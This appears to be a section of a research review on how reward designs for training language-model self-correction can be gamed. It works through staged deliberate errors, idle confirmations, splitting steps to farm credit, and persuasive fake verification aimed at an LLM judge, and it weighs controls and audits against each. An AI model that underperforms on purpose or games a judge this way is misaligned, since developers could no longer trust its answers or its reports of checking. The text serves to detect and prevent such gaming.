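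SCoRe, an earlier method for training self-correction, in theory gives models the largest incentive to make a mistake on purpose and then fix it. In its second stage, each right attempt earns 1, and the second attempt also earns ten times the improvement over the first. If the first attempt is credited with the rewards for both, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 11, while two right answers earn 2. Abbasloo and Cheng trained two base models with SCoRe. On Gemma-2 9B, the SCoRe version's first answers averaged 32.9% across nine benchmarks, while the other trained versions reached about 37%. SCoRe's first answers were still better than the base model's 27.0%, and on Qwen3-8B there was no such gap between SCoRe and the other trained versions.

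Abbasloo and Cheng do not attribute the weaker first answers to staging, and there are other explanations. The three training runs varied a lot, about 5% of first attempts in training were unreadable, and SCoRe's first stage is designed to keep the first attempt close to the base model's.

### What their controls can detect

Abbasloo and Cheng check for gaming in three ways, starting with whether first answers get worse. With Self-Disagreement, first-answer accuracy averaged 55.6% on Qwen3-8B and 36.9% on Gemma-2 9B. The best comparison is a model trained only to answer correctly, since it has no second answer to improve. It reached 54.1% and 37.0%, so any staging of worse first answers must have been too small to see or offset by better first answers elsewhere. Abbasloo and Cheng call this check a control and not a result, because training raised first-answer accuracy in every version.

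The second check is how often the final answer repeats the challenger's. This happened 69.3% of the time when training ran the exchange but rewarded only the first answer. The rate fell to between 39.3% and 41.9% in the versions that rewarded a correct verdict, and was 70.5% in a version that removed the verdict. The drop is evidence against one form of staging, in which the model gives a wrong answer and waits for the challenger to supply the right one. It provides little evidence about whether a model makes an error and corrects it unaided.

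The third check is for malformed answers. Fewer than 2% of first and final answers were unreadable in every version except SCoRe on Gemma.

Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that all three checks are one-sided, because a model that rejects good objections passes every one. They therefore penalize that failure in the reward and measure it separately. When they tested the trained model against 17 different challengers, they found that it had become harder to correct.

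| Model | Keeps a right answer against a wrong challenge (%) | Reaches the right answer after a right challenge to a wrong one (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.3 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 88.9 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 25.1 | 93.2 |
| Gemma-2 9B, after | 89.5 | 55.4 |

The trade was worthwhile overall, since final accuracy on these exchanges rose from 63.5% to 75.8% for Qwen3-8B. The model still changed its answers at times, accepting about half of the correct challenges. When Abbasloo and Cheng raised the penalty for stubbornness from 0.5 to 2, they mostly traded less stubbornness for more abandoned correct answers. The model accepted 6.5 percentage points more of the correct challenges but kept 5.3 points fewer of its correct answers.

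### Protecting the first answer

A larger reward for a correct first answer reduces the incentive for staging, but it can also discourage genuine corrections. Suppose that one of four SRPO responses is wrong both times, one corrects its mistake, and two are right throughout. The corrected response gets a reward of 0.5, which is the group's mean, so its advantage is 0. If the reward for a correct first answer were 1 instead of 0.5, the four rewards would be 0, 0.5, 1.25 and 1.25. The corrected response's advantage would be −0.47, so training would make both its mistake and its useful reflection less likely.

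Masking avoids this by leaving the first answer's tokens out of the update. Bensal and colleagues used it to reward only the reflection on a failed attempt. Their reward creates an incentive for staging, because a success on the first try earns nothing, but masking kept training from directly reinforcing the failed attempt. First-try accuracy rose, which is some evidence that the protection worked. However, masking also keeps the reward from directly improving the first answer. And because all the tokens depend on the same weights, training on the reflection can still change how the model answers.

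Abbasloo and Cheng mask the challenger's text for a similar reason. The same model writes the challenge and responds to it, so without the mask it might learn to write objections that are easy to dismiss. To check whether the challenges had become easier anyway, they tested the trained model against a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-8B. Final accuracy was 73.2%, compared with 60.5% for the base model arguing against itself, so the gain can't come from a weaker opponent.

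Their method, though, trains on the first and final answers as one response, without masking the first, so the reward for the first answer has to prevent staging on its own.

### Confirming without checking

Wan and colleagues argue that SRPO discourages empty reflections because it rewards reflections for being useful, not just for being present. This holds when the first answer is wrong, since an empty reflection won't fix it. But when the first answer is right, the model earns as much by copying it as by rechecking it.

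An idle confirmation, which just copies the earlier answer, can even earn more than a real check. A real check occasionally turns a right answer into a wrong one, which lowers the reward by 0.5, and copying avoids that risk. Copying therefore has the higher expected reward whenever a check would lower expected accuracy. If a check corrects only 5% of wrong answers and spoils 1% of right ones, this happens on any question the model gets right more than about 83% of the time. This follows from the reward values; the published results for SRPO don't show how many confirmations were idle.

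Setting the bonus for keeping a right answer to zero would stop empty reflections from earning anything when reflection is optional. But every SRPO response is supposed to contain a second solution, so careful and empty confirmations would both lose the same 0.25, and the difference between their rewards would not change.

Removing the bonus also removes the margin by which keeping a right answer outscored staging an error and correcting it. Both would earn 0.5, so the difference would depend on smaller terms, such as SRPO's length term. After a 400-token first solution, a 100-token confirmation earns about 0.005 for length, while a 400-token correction earns 0.1. Staging would then earn about 0.095 more. Developers could restore the margin by cutting the bonus for a correction to 0.25, but that would halve the reward for fixing a real mistake.

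Another approach is to ask for a judgement that can be wrong. In Self-Disagreement, a model that always defends its answer loses the 0.4 reward for the verdict whenever the challenger is right. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained a version that replaced the challenge with a fixed passage of vague criticism containing no answer. The right verdict was then always "incorrect", so the model could earn the 0.4 without examining anything. On Qwen3-8B, that version raised final accuracy by 2.7 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the full method. The smaller gain may mean that an automatic verdict teaches less, but the fixed passage also gave the model no argument to learn from.

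This remedy requires two more passages of text for every answer and a reference answer to score the verdict. It also doesn't guarantee that the model examines the argument. Abbasloo and Cheng point out that a model could earn credit for its verdicts by endorsing the challenger whenever the two answers agree. In training, the model endorsed 41.8% of challenges, close to the 39.5% that were right. On another set, where 60.4% were right, it endorsed 62.0%. Its verdicts therefore responded to the questions, but matching the overall rate doesn't show that the individual verdicts were right.

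### Splitting and delaying progress

Rewards for individual steps allow a model to collect several bonuses for one improvement. *OPERA* credits a step if it contains a reflection marker and makes the reference text even slightly more probable. Suppose a model finds a better ending for a story. If it reveals the idea in one marked step, the step-wise score is 0.46. If it reveals the idea gradually over four steps, each beginning with "wait", the score is 0.96. Since this score has a weight of 0.7, splitting adds about 0.35 to the reward. The rest of the reward comes from a ranking, where moving from last to first adds at most 0.3. Further steps earn diminishing credit, which limits splitting but doesn't prevent it.

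Steps that make the reference less probable carry no penalty, which allows a small-scale version of the staged error. The model could suggest a bad plot twist in an unmarked step, then write "but that doesn't fit" and drop it. If the twist lowers the reference's probability and dropping it raises the probability again, the second step earns credit even though the story is unchanged. The model could also keep its early reasoning vague and save its good ideas for marked steps, because an idea in an unmarked step earns no step-wise credit.

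The causal importance score that Yu and colleagues used has a related weakness. The score is higher the later the answer's probability jumps, so a model can raise it by delaying that jump, even without markers. These exploits are all inferred from the formulas, not from observed behaviour. The lower scores that *OPERA* reports for step-wise credit alone don't show which exploit, if any, was responsible.

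A per-token penalty is a poor defence against splitting because the extra markers are short. Going from one credited step to two adds about 0.21 to the reward. If the split takes five extra tokens, the penalty would have to be about 0.042 per token to cancel the gain. 1,000 tokens of reasoning would then lose 42 points, when the whole reward is at most 1. A penalty works better against long, repetitive confirmations, though it also discourages useful checks on easy problems.

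Subtracting the drops would stop a model from earning credit by going back and forth. If every step counts, marked or not, the changes add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\log P_j - \log P_{j-1}\right) = \log P_n - \log P_0$$

where $P_0$ is the reference's probability before any reasoning and $P_n$ its probability after the last step. Splitting and delay no longer help, because only the end points matter. But $P_0$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so the reward now depends only on where the reasoning ends. It can't distinguish a useful check from any other useful step, which was the reason for scoring steps in the first place.

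### Writing for the judge

The rubric in RLERR doesn't include a check for staged errors, though a language model judge could notice that an error looks staged. Fixing an error earns at least 6 out of 10, and the sample output in the judge's instructions gives an 8 for noticing a missed coefficient. A response with no errors to fix needs a second method or an unusual insight to score as well.

Wang and colleagues combine this score with an outcome reward, but a response with a staged error can reach the right answer just as a clean solution can. If all the responses to a question are correct, they get the same outcome reward, and the judge's score decides which ones training favours. The judge is also instructed to look for reflection at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double check". A model that corrects itself without such phrases may get no credit, which restores some of the incentive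 to use them.

Staged mistakes are only a possibility here. Wang and colleagues test whether their models can correct mistakes, but those mistakes come from another model, so the test can't show whether the models stage their own. They also note that the model may become too cautious and try to correct steps that were already valid. The rubric penalizes this only if the judge recognizes that the step was valid.

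The model might also learn to describe checks persuasively. Because the judge has no reference answer, a fluent claim to have verified the result by a second method might score nearly as high as a sound derivation, especially on a problem that the judge can't solve. Abbasloo and Cheng describe this limit in their own study, where three frontier models judged whether a response to a challenge was genuine reasoning. The judges agreed well with each other, but they saw only the written reasoning, so they couldn't separate good reasoning from good presentation. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore relied only on the low scores, which identify responses that give in without an argument. They didn't use the ratings as a reward, so their models had no incentive to impress the judges.

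Developers can look for all of these exploits by auditing the model on held-out problems that don't contribute to the reward. For staged errors, they should compare first-answer accuracy with that of a matching run trained only on outcomes. Small effects are hard to detect this way. With 327 questions and an accuracy of about 70%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,100 questions. The matching run can nearly double the training compute. For judged reflections, a second judge not used in training can rescore a sample, although it may overrate the same wording as the first.

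A more direct test for staging is to tell the model that it has only one attempt. If its first answers are clearly more accurate than when it is allowed a second attempt, some of its mistakes with two attempts were probably avoidable. The test can miss a habit that training has made automatic, because the model may then give a wrong first answer in both cases.
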